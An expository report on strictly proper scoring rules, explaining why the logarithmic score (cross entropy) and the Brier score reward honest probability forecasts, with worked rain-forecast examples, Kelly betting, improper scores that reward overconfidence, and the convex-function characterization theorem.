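# Strictly proper scoring rules and why training on cross entropy recovers the true predictive distribution

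## Probability forecasts and how they are scored

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the outcome has occurred. Meteorologists were using such rules on rain forecasts by 1950, and economists, psychologists and the organizers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them. Most modern classifiers and language models learn by optimizing one of these rules, the logarithmic score, which is called cross-entropy loss in machine learning. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best score on average only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

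A probability forecast is harder to grade than a plain prediction. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, and it rains. A prediction of "rain" would have been right, but one day's weather cannot show that 70% was right or wrong, because both rain and dry weather are possible under a forecast of 60%, 70% or 95%. Nobody observes the true probability. A computer program that learns probabilities from weather records faces the same difficulty, because the records list only wet and dry days. Scoring rules address this by comparing each forecast with what happened, using a formula whose average is best when the forecast equals the true probability.

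### Scores and expected scores

The outcomes are a list of possibilities, exactly one of which will occur, such as rain or no rain, or cold, normal or warm. A forecast p is a probability distribution over that list. It gives each outcome i a probability pᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. With only two outcomes one number is enough, so in the rain example p will stand for the probability of rain. A scoring rule S(p, i) is the reward for forecast p when outcome i occurs.

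The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

S(p, i) = ln pᵢ

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), it is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, here with a minus sign to make it a reward:

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared distances over all possible outcomes. With two outcomes, this sum is exactly twice the value of the shorter formula. Neither the factor of two nor the base of the logarithm affects which forecast is best.

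Throughout this report, higher scores are better, and both of these rules have a maximum of zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) also treat scores as rewards in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference on the subject. Machine learning reverses the sign and minimizes a loss. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) say that most recent work in statistics does the same, and that with this orientation "scoring rules should be called loss functions". The mathematics is the same either way, but a reader who moves between papers has to check the sign.

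One score on one day settles very little. If it rains, a forecast of 0.9 earns ln 0.9 = −0.105 and a forecast of 0.7 earns only −0.357, so the bolder forecast wins whether or not the boldness had any basis. What matters is the expected score, the average over the outcomes that might occur, each weighted by its probability under some distribution q:

S(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + q₂S(p, 2) + … + qₘS(p, m)

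Let q give rain a probability of 0.7. The expected logarithmic score of a forecast p is then 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p). The table compares several forecasts.

| Forecast of rain | Log score if it rains | Log score if it stays dry | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 | −0.22 |
| **0.7** | −0.357 | −1.204 | **−0.611** | **−0.21** |
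| 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.639 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −0.30 |

Both expected scores peak at a forecast of 0.7, the true probability of rain. Raising the forecast to 0.9 increases the logarithmic score by 0.251 if it rains and reduces it by 1.099 if it does not. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.251, or about 0.18, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 1.099, or about 0.33, so the higher forecast lowers the expected score.

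### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score under q than q itself, whatever q may be:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasting the true probability q gives a better expected score than any other forecast p. Simple algebra shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, its expected value is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the squared term, which is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but the proof needs an inequality about logarithms.

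A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One example is scoring by the percentage of correct calls, where a forecast gets one point if the outcome it favored occurs and half a point if it was exactly 0.5. When q is 0.7, an honest forecast scores 0.7 points on average and no forecast scores more, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 also average 0.7 points. Rewarding a forecaster this way reveals which outcome the forecaster thinks is likelier, but not how much likelier.

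Other natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. The expected score at q = 0.7 is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which rises with p, so an honest forecast of p = 0.7 has an expected score of only 0.58, while a forecast of p = 1 has 0.70.

Cross entropy is the expected logarithmic loss, −S(p, q) for the logarithmic score. In the table it is 0.765 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.611 for the honest forecast. The lower figure is the entropy of q, which comes from the uncertainty of the weather and is the lowest expected loss any forecaster can achieve. This minimum varies from place to place. Where the chance of rain is 1% every day, an honest forecaster has an expected loss of only 0.056, but is no more skilled than a colleague in a changeable climate whose loss is ten times as large. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery regard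 two forecasters' scores as directly comparable only if both forecast the same set of situations.

Strictly proper rules all give q the best expected score, but they can rank other forecasts differently. In the table, the Brier score ranks 0.6 and 0.8 equally, while the logarithmic score slightly favors 0.6. A forecast of 1.0 has an infinite expected penalty under the logarithmic score but a finite one under the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in ranking imperfect forecasts persist even with infinite data, so the choice of rule matters whenever the perfect forecast is unattainable.

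### Belief or data

Nothing in the inequality depends on where q comes from, and the literature reads it in two ways.

If q is the forecaster's own belief, the inequality describes the forecaster's incentive. The forecaster knows q, and the person paying for the forecast does not. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who wants the highest expected score will report q unaltered. The report is then honest, but it can still be inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain on days of a certain kind, when it actually rains on 40% of them. The forecaster expects a report of 0.7 to score best. Over many such days, that report will have an average logarithmic score of about −0.865, whereas a forecast of 0.4 would have averaged −0.673.

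If q is instead the distribution that generates the outcomes, the inequality gives a way to learn q from data. Nobody knows q, but the average score can be computed from the forecasts and recorded outcomes, and over many days it comes close to the expected score under q. Adjusting the forecasts to raise this average therefore tends to move them toward q. Gneiting and Raftery describe a general estimation method based on this principle, in which one chooses a strictly proper rule and then picks the model parameters with the highest mean score on the data. With the logarithmic score, this method is maximum likelihood, the most widely used way of fitting a statistical model. It recovers the true distribution only under certain conditions, including enough data and a model that can represent that distribution.

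The example shows why a forecaster's belief needs to be distinguished from the observed frequency. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 has no reason to report anything else. But if only 40% of those days are wet, the average score over the record would improve if the forecasts were lowered toward 0.4, which reveals both the error and the direction of the correction.

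Learning also gives propriety a purpose when the forecaster has no incentive to misreport, as with a numerical weather model. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats whether a human or a machine produced the probabilities as obviously irrelevant to scoring. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) defends proper scores without appealing to a forecaster's behavior, arguing that only they evaluate forecasts consistently. An improper rule can give another forecast a better expected score than q even when the outcomes come from q, which is undesirable in a measure of forecast quality.

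### Why calibration is not enough

One way to check a forecaster's 70% is to collect all the days given that probability and count how many were wet. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the cases given 40% occur. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts carried information, since rain was much rarer after low forecasts than after high ones, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities to match the frequencies.

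Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives only the average rate of rain. A second forecaster, who watches the barometer, says 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 were wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 were wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration therefore cannot distinguish the two, although only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

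A strictly proper score does tell them apart. The forecaster with the barometer averages −0.12 on the Brier score against −0.21 for the constant forecast, and −0.403 against −0.611 on the logarithmic score. For the Brier score the difference has a simple anatomy. With the sign reversed to make it a loss, the average score splits into three parts:

average loss = calibration error − resolution + base-rate variance

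Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days given that probability. It is zero for both forecasters. The base-rate variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both, because they forecast the same weather. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies of rain and the overall rate of 30%, and it measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is zero for the constant forecast and 0.09 for the forecaster with the barometer, which accounts for the entire difference between their scores of 0.21 and 0.12.

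Both forecasters have the right probabilities. It rains on 30% of all days and on 90% of the days when the barometer looks bad. The forecasters differ in their information set, meaning what each can see when making the forecast. "The true probability of rain tomorrow" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the information, and a learner that sees only the calendar can at best learn the probability of rain given the date.

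Gneiting and Raftery use "sharpness" to mean how strongly a forecast concentrates probability on some outcomes over others. They note that forecasts taken from long-run weather records are calibrated by construction but are often not sharp. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since anyone can claim to be certain. They describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

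Brier had already worked through a small case of this kind, using ten actual forecasts with rain on three of the occasions. The forecaster's loss was 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. A constant forecast of 30% would have given a loss of 0.42, and a constant 20%, as a slightly wrong almanac might suggest, would have given 0.44. Most of the forecaster's advantage came from giving rain a higher probability on the occasions when it fell, since getting the overall rate right made very little difference.

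### Origins

Brier wanted a way of checking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected in order to score better. The 1950 paper proves only that the best constant forecast equals the observed frequencies, and argues informally for the rest. I. J. Good suggested a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates in a September 1951 lecture, published in 1952 as *Rational Decisions*, which is the usual source for the logarithmic score. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the modern concept of propriety and characterized the rules that have it. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so as to learn the weatherman's actual subjective probabilities, and admitted to an error in the two-outcome case that McCarthy had never gone back to understand. The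 word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended McCarthy's characterization from finite lists of outcomes to probability densities. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) then extended the theory to general probability spaces, with one theorem that relates every proper rule, under mild conditions, to a convex function.

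## Why an honest report gets the best expected logarithmic score

When the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has a better expected logarithmic score than 0.6 or 0.8. With only two outcomes, elementary calculus is enough to prove that 0.7 also scores better in expectation than every other forecast. A simple inequality about logarithms proves that an honest forecast is best for any finite number of outcomes, and it also explains how cross entropy, entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence are related.

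### Two outcomes

Let q be the probability of rain and p the forecast. The expected logarithmic score is

S(p, q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of ln p is 1/p, and the derivative of ln(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so the slope of the expected score is

dS/dp = q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − p. The expected score therefore rises until p reaches q and falls after that, so its only peak is at p = q. If rain is certain or impossible, only the first or second term remains, and the best forecast is 1 or 0 respectively.

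The two fractions in the slope show why the forecaster does best by reporting q. Raising the forecast p by a small amount d adds about d/p to the score if it rains and subtracts about d/(1 − p) if it stays dry. Suppose q is 0.7. At a forecast of 0.7, the gain is 1.43d with probability 0.7 and the loss is 3.33d with probability 0.3, so the expected gain and expected loss both equal d and cancel. At a forecast of 0.9, the expected gain is only 0.78d and the expected loss is 3d, so the forecaster can improve the expected score by lowering the forecast.

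Because the slope of the expected score is zero at its peak, small misstatements lower it very little. For a report p near the belief q, the expected loss is roughly (p − q)² / [2q(1 − q)]. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.71 loses about 0.00024 on average, while one who reports 0.9 loses 0.154, over 600 times as much. Strict propriety guarantees that any report other than the belief lowers the expected score, but the loss from rounding is negligible.

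### Any finite number of outcomes

The general proof goes by the name of Gibbs' inequality, after the nineteenth-century physicist J. Willard Gibbs. It starts from the fact that

ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x

The line x − 1 touches the curve ln x at x = 1, where both are zero and have slope 1. The curve bends downward everywhere, so it lies below the line at every other point.

Now put x = pᵢ/qᵢ for each outcome i that has a positive probability under q. Multiply both sides by qᵢ and add up over those outcomes:

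Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The qᵢ add up to 1, and the pᵢ add up to 1 or less because the forecast may have put some probability on outcomes that q rules out. The left-hand side is S(p, q) − S(q, q), the expected score of the forecast p minus that of an honest report. It is never positive, so the logarithmic score is proper.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. The first inequality is an equality only if pᵢ/qᵢ = 1 for every outcome with qᵢ > 0, so p and q must agree on those outcomes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so p is zero on the remaining outcomes, as q is, and therefore p = q. If p gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur, the left-hand side is minus infinity and the inequality holds trivially.

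Suppose a forecaster believes that the probabilities of a cold, normal and warm month are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but reports 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The honest report has an expected score of −1.030 and the altered one −1.055. Moving 0.1 of probability from cold to normal raises the score by 0.288 if the month is normal and lowers it by 0.223 if it is cold. The gain is larger than the loss, but the expected score falls because the forecaster believes the gain has a probability of 0.3 and the loss 0.5.

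The argument also applies to continuous quantities such as temperature if probability densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. Lindgren (2026) proves strict propriety for densities this way in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*.

### Cross entropy, entropy and KL divergence

Reversing the sign turns the expected score into an expected loss, the cross entropy. Since ln pᵢ = ln qᵢ − ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), it splits into two parts:

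−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

cross entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy depends only on q, so changing the forecast p cannot lower it. Minimizing cross entropy over p, with q held fixed, therefore also minimizes the KL divergence, which is the additional loss from reporting p instead of q. By Gibbs' inequality, this additional loss is never negative and is zero only when the report is honest, that is, when p = q.

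For a 70% chance of rain the three quantities, in units of natural logarithms called nats, are as follows.

| Forecast of rain | Expected log score | Cross entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The last column can also be computed directly from the formula. For the forecast of 0.9, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154. The first term is negative because a forecast of 0.9 scores better than one of 0.7 on wet days, but the sum can never be negative.

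KL divergence resembles a distance between two distributions, but its value depends on which one generates the outcomes. Reporting 0.9 when the probability is 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.154, but swapping the two probabilities reduces the loss to 0.116.

In practice nobody knows q, so nobody can compute its entropy. Roulston and Smith (2002) conclude in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* that forecasters cannot tell when they have reached a perfect forecast. The difference between two forecasters' losses on the same days is more informative than either loss alone, because the entropy cancels and only the difference between their KL divergences remains.

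Roulston and Smith also describe a partial check that needs no knowledge of q. A forecaster who believes p expects a loss equal to the entropy of p, so over many forecasts the average loss should match the average entropy of the forecasts. The forecaster who says 0.7 on days when it rains 40% of the time expects a loss of 0.611 and gets 0.865, which exposes the error. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, since a forecaster who always gives the long-run rate of rain also passes.

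### Zero probability and infinite loss

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs incurs an infinite loss, and no number of good forecasts can make the average loss finite again. By their own beliefs, forecasters risk this only if they report zero probability for an outcome they consider improbable but possible, which an honest forecaster never does.

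Weather forecasters can easily give zero probability to a possible event by accident. They often run a numerical model several times from slightly different starting conditions and read probabilities off the resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble. If all 50 runs predict a warmer day than usual, the raw proportions give a colder day a probability of zero. That zero reflects the limited number of runs and the model's imperfections more than any knowledge that a colder day is impossible. Roulston and Smith cite "Cromwell's rule", under which only truly impossible events should get zero probability. They propose adding one fictitious run and dividing it equally among the possible outcomes. With 50 real runs and two outcomes, the colder day then gets a probability of 0.5/51, or about 1%, and the loss if it occurs is 4.6 nats instead of infinity.

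People disagree about whether such a severe penalty is desirable. A user may want it if wrongly calling an event impossible would be disastrous. But one careless zero probability can decide a comparison between two forecasting systems, regardless of what happened on the other days. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* concludes that evaluating forecasts that keep such zeros requires a different score.

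### The score as code length

The logarithmic loss also measures the length of a message. In Roulston and Smith's example, two people have the same probability forecast, and one of them learns what happened and has to tell the other in as few binary digits as possible. They agree beforehand on a code that gives shorter messages to more likely outcomes. Claude Shannon showed that the best code for a forecast p uses −log₂ pᵢ binary digits, or bits, for outcome i. This is the logarithmic loss with base 2 instead of the natural logarithm. Roulston and Smith call it "ignorance" because it is the information that the second person still lacks.

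Suppose the forecast gives sun, cloud, rain and snow the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A suitable code is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. If the forecast is right, the average message takes 1.75 bits, which is the entropy. A code that gave every outcome two digits would take 2 bits. If all four outcomes are equally likely instead, the first code averages 2.25 bits. The best code for that weather would average 2 bits, and the extra quarter of a bit is the KL divergence.

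For rain with a probability of 0.7, the entropy of 0.611 nats is 0.88 bits. A code built on the forecast of 0.9 needs 1.10 bits a day on average, so the two people would save space by throwing the forecast away and using one digit for wet and another for dry. (An average below one bit a day is possible only if they encode many days together.)

### The score as a gambler's growth rate

In the betting interpretation, a gambler divides all available money between rain and no rain each day, and a bookmaker pays two dollars for every dollar on the winning outcome. Someone who puts a fraction p on rain multiplies the money by 2p if it rains and by 2(1 − p) if it stays dry. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows each day by an average of

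q ln(2p) + (1 − q) ln[2(1 − p)] = ln 2 + S(p, q)

The term ln 2 is the same however the gambler divides the money, so wealth grows fastest under the division with the best expected logarithmic score, which is p = q.

If seven of ten days are wet, a gambler who starts with $100 and divides all their money 70 to 30 between rain and dry each day ends with 100 × 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about $228. A gambler who divides it 90 to 10 ends with about $49, because the larger losses on dry days outweigh the larger gains on wet days. A gambler who puts everything on rain has nothing left after the first dry day, which corresponds to the infinite penalty the logarithmic score gives a forecast that assigned zero probability to what happened.

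*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives this result for a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers know them. The teams are evenly matched and the odds are even. If the wire is right 70% of the time, the gambler should stake 40% of the money on the reported winner and keep the rest, which has the same effect as dividing all of it 70–30 between the two teams. In the long run, the capital then grows by a factor of 2^0.119 per game, and the wire transmits 0.119 bits of information per game. Whatever the odds, the gambler should divide the money according to the probabilities, provided the bookmaker takes no cut.

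Kelly has the gambler maximize the expected logarithm of wealth because the logarithm "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. This reason does not depend on how much the gambler values money. With probability one, a gambler who follows this rule eventually gets ahead, and stays ahead, of a rival who always stakes some other fraction. Kelly acknowledges that the proof covers only rivals who keep to a fixed division of their money. It also requires that the gambler can reinvest the winnings.

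The advice changes for a gambler who can't reinvest. Kelly imagines one whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Even a gambler who does reinvest gets the highest expected wealth by betting everything on rain each day. After ten days, $100 becomes about $2,900 on average, but the gambler has a 2.8% chance of ending up with $102,400 and a 97.2% chance of ending up with nothing.

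If the bookmaker sets the odds from a rival forecast, the gambler's wealth grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two logarithmic scores, so only the better forecaster can expect to profit. Hagedorn and Smith (2008), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, turn this into a game for explaining forecast quality to funding agencies. Alice runs a casino that takes bets on the temperature category at London's Heathrow airport ten days ahead, and she sets the odds from her own probabilities. Bette divides her money among the categories according to hers. Each round multiplies Bette's money by her probability for the category that occurs, divided by Alice's. If Alice uses long-run records to give each of five categories a probability of 0.2, and Bette gives 0.4 to the one that occurs, Bette's money doubles. Hagedorn and Smith report the result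 over many rounds as an effective daily interest rate, which expresses the logarithmic score in terms familiar to accountants. Good had already suggested that the funding of the British Met Office should vary with its logarithmic score.

The financial interpretation works only with the right rules. In a variant of the game, each player bets a fixed stake in the other's casino every day, and success is measured by Bette's return minus Alice's. Hagedorn and Smith warn that a perfect forecast can then do worse than an imperfect one. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and Alice says 0.2. Bette's expected advantage is 1.563 stakes if she uses the correct 0.7, but 1.575 if she uses 0.74, because exaggerating exploits Alice's error.

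### Scores that reward overconfidence

The linear score, which is improper, is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes one of two outcomes has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.70 from claiming certainty and 0.58 from reporting honestly. The expected linear score, Σ qᵢpᵢ, is an average of the true probabilities qᵢ, weighted by the forecast probabilities pᵢ. It is highest when all the weight falls on the largest qᵢ, so the best report puts everything on the most likely outcome. Kelly's gambler with one dollar a week has the same incentive. Equal increases in a probability always raise the linear score by the same amount, but they raise the logarithmic score by less each time.

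Penalizing overconfidence repairs the linear score. Doubling the linear score and subtracting the sum of the squared forecast probabilities gives 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ², which is 1 minus Brier's original score. An honest forecast now scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of certainty scores only 0.40. The corrected score depends on the whole forecast, including the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur.

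For continuous quantities the forecast is a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval, and the linear score is the height of the curve at the observed value. Gneiting and Raftery show by counterexample that this score is not proper. Suppose the forecaster's belief is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reporting that belief gives an expected linear score of 1/(2√π), or 0.282. Reporting a uniform density between −ε and ε gives an expected score equal to the average height of the bell curve over that interval. If ε is below √(ln 2), about 0.83, the bell curve is higher than 0.282 throughout the interval, so the uniform forecast scores better. With ε = 0.5 its expected score is 0.383. The forecaster believes that the outcome will fall outside this interval 62% of the time, but the uniform forecast assigns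 that probability zero, so its expected logarithmic score is minus infinity.

The same happens with normal distributions. Suppose the true distribution has standard deviation s, and the forecast has the correct mean but standard deviation t. The expected linear score is 1/√[2π(s² + t²)], which increases as t shrinks toward zero, so a narrower forecast always scores better. The expected logarithmic score is −ln t − s²/(2t²), apart from a constant, and peaks at t = s. If the forecast's mean is instead off by b, Roulston and Smith show that the variance with the best expected logarithmic score is s² + b², which is larger than the true variance.

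When the forecast is a density but the recorded values are discrete, such as temperatures in whole degrees, a forecaster can raise the logarithmic score by putting narrow spikes at those values, because a density's height has no upper limit. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a prediction competition in 2005. It disappears if the forecast instead assigns probabilities to the values that can occur.

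Another improper score is the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians introduced in the 1990s to compare models. As a loss, it adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean:

loss = (μ − x)² + σ²

In the loss (x − μ)² + σ², μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast and x is the observed value. If the outcomes have mean m and variance s², the expected loss is s² + (m − μ)² + σ², which is lowest when μ = m and σ = 0. A forecaster who expects a temperature of 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, therefore has an expected loss of 8 for reporting that forecast and 4 for reporting exactly 10 degrees with no uncertainty. The formula looks reasonable because it seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. Lindgren traces the mistake to the formula's resemblance to the sum of squared bias and variance, an interpretation that would be right only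 if the forecast distribution were the true one.

Lindgren's recommended replacement, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, is just as easy to compute. Written again as a loss, it is (x − μ)²/σ² + ln σ². Dividing by the variance increases the penalty for errors when the forecaster claimed to be precise, and the logarithm penalizes claiming too little precision. The expected loss is lowest when both the mean and the variance are correct. The score doesn't depend on any other feature of the forecast, so it is proper but not strictly proper. For normal forecasts it is twice the logarithmic loss, apart from a constant.

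### A test on weather forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery tested such scores by using them to tune a real forecasting system. They used 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The University of Washington's ensemble produced five forecasts for each occasion by running one numerical weather model from starting conditions supplied by different weather centers. The data contain 16,015 records, each with the five forecasts and the pressure later observed.

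The five forecasts were too close together. Their average had a root mean square error of 3.30 millibars against the observed pressure, but their typical spread was only 2.13 millibars, so a forecaster who used that spread as the uncertainty would have been overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery therefore used a normal distribution centered on the average of the five forecasts and multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by an inflation factor r. They computed the average score over all records for values of r up to 5, and expected the best value to be above 1, possibly near 3.30/2.13 = 1.55.

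They compared six scores. The quadratic score is the repaired linear score for densities, and the spherical score divides the density at the observed value by a measure of the forecast's concentration. The continuous ranked probability score adds up, over all thresholds, the Brier scores for whether the pressure will be at or below each threshold. The probability score, which the Canadian meteorologist Laurence Wilson and two colleagues proposed in 1999, is the probability the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the observed one.

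| Score | Proper | Inflation factor with the best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | yes | 2.41 |
| Quadratic | yes | 2.18 |
| Spherical | yes | 1.84 |
| Continuous ranked probability | yes | 1.62 |
| Linear | no | 0.05 |
| Probability score | no | 0.02 |

Wider forecasts would have scored better under all four proper scores, while the best forecasts under the two improper ones would have had almost no uncertainty. At r = 0.05, a typical forecast would have had a standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, though the actual errors were about thirty times as large.

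Nobody knows the true distribution of the pressure on those days, so the study cannot show directly which inflation factor was right. As a check that involves no scoring rule, Gneiting and Raftery counted how often the observed pressure fell inside the forecasts' central intervals. The 50% intervals contained half the observations at r = 1.78, and the 90% intervals contained 90% of them at r = 2.11. Both values of r lie within the range given by the proper scores and are far from 0.05.

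The proper scores also gave considerably different inflation factors. No single factor can make a normal curve match the true distribution on every occasion, and proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasts. The logarithmic score gave the largest factor because on some occasions the five forecasts were nearly identical and wrong. The resulting narrow densities had extremely low values at the observed pressure, and only a large factor could limit the penalties. Gneiting and Raftery considered the continuous ranked probability score an attractive alternative because, in their experience, extreme cases affect it less.

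Wilson responded to these findings by running a similar experiment, described in the slides *Another look at Proper Scoring Rules* (Wilson and Gneiting, 2007). He took about 18,000 temperature forecasts from 209 Canadian stations, multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by up to 5 or divided it by up to 20, and scored the results with both the probability score and the logarithmic score. In the slides, Wilson and Gneiting also ask whether propriety matters enough to outweigh convenience and ease of understanding, and mention "nearly proper" scores as a possible compromise. In *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, Wilson (2008) accepts that linear scores are not proper but finds them "appealing in their simplicity in practice".

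A
 score's simplicity could justify using it if the best report were close to the forecaster's belief. Some skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, nearly meet this condition, because the advantage of misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. The linear score does not. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 gains 0.12 per forecast in expectation by reporting 1 instead of 0.7, however many forecasts there are, and 1 is also the best report for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.51.

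## How convex functions generate every strictly proper rule, and what singles out the logarithmic one

The logarithmic and Brier scores are strictly proper and the linear score is not, but so far each of these results has needed its own proof. Gneiting and Raftery's characterization theorem replaces these proofs with a single test, based on an honest forecaster's expected score as a function of the forecaster's beliefs. This function is convex for every proper rule, and the tangents of any convex function define a proper rule. A great many rules are therefore proper, but if there are three or more outcomes and the score may depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule.

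### A curve and its tangent lines

Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q, so that G(q) = S(q, q). For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This curve is zero at both ends, where the forecaster is certain, and sags to −0.25 in the middle. It is strictly convex: a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above it. (For a function that is merely convex, the line may also run along the curve, but never below it.)

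For a fixed report p, the expected score qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0) is a straight line in the belief q, running from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. For a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, the line rises from −0.81 to −0.01. It touches the curve at q = 0.9, where both equal −0.09, and lies below the curve everywhere else.

Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent line, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that line at their own belief. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 expects a score of −0.25, the height at 0.7 of the tangent drawn at 0.9. If they report 0.7 instead, they expect −0.21, the height of the curve itself. No tangent is higher than that at 0.7, because every tangent lies on or below the curve.

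The two scores are the heights of the tangent at the edges. If G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p, the height of the tangent at any belief q is

G(p) + (q − p)G′(p)

Setting q = 1 gives the score if the event happens, and setting q = 0 gives the score if it does not. Drawing a convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 and reading off where its tangents meet the edges therefore gives a new scoring rule.

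### The theorem and its proof

With more than two outcomes, a surface replaces the curve and flat planes replace the lines. The surface has a slope G′ᵢ(p) for each outcome i, and the general formula is

S(p, i) = G(p) + G′ᵢ(p) − Σ pⱼG′ⱼ(p)

By the theorem, a regular scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex function G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. If the graph of G has a corner at p, many planes touch it there without rising above it. Each is a subtangent, and any of them can be used in the formula.

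One direction of the proof starts from a convex G. Averaging the formula over outcomes drawn from q gives

S(p, q) = G(p) + Σ G′ⱼ(p)(qⱼ − pⱼ)

The expected score S(p, q) is the height at q of the plane that touches the graph of G at p. Because G is convex, that plane lies at or below the graph, so S(p, q) ≤ G(q), with equality when p = q. The rule is therefore proper. If G is strictly convex, the plane touches the graph only at p, so every report p other than q has a lower expected score than q.

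Conversely, any proper rule S gives a convex function G(q) = S(q, q). Because S is proper, G(q) is the maximum of S(p, q) over all reports p. For each fixed p, S(p, q) is linear in q. Its value at a mixture of two beliefs is therefore the weighted average of its values at those beliefs, neither of which exceeds G there. This holds for every p, so G at the mixture is at most the same weighted average of its own values at the two beliefs, which makes G convex. The linear function for report p equals G at p and never exceeds it elsewhere, so it is a subtangent of G at p, as the theorem requires.

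If the rule is strictly proper, G cannot be linear along any segment between two distributions. The plane for a report in the middle of such a segment would touch G along the whole segment, so a forecaster whose belief lay elsewhere on it could report the middle and expect the same score as for reporting that belief.

A rule is regular if all its scores are finite, except that a forecast may score minus infinity when an outcome occurs that it gave zero probability. This exception allows the logarithmic score, for which G stays finite because the infinite penalty never enters an honest forecaster's own expected score. Without the regularity condition, a rule that gave every forecast minus infinity would count as proper, since no report would do better than an honest one, but its G would be minus infinity everywhere.

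### Scores from their functions

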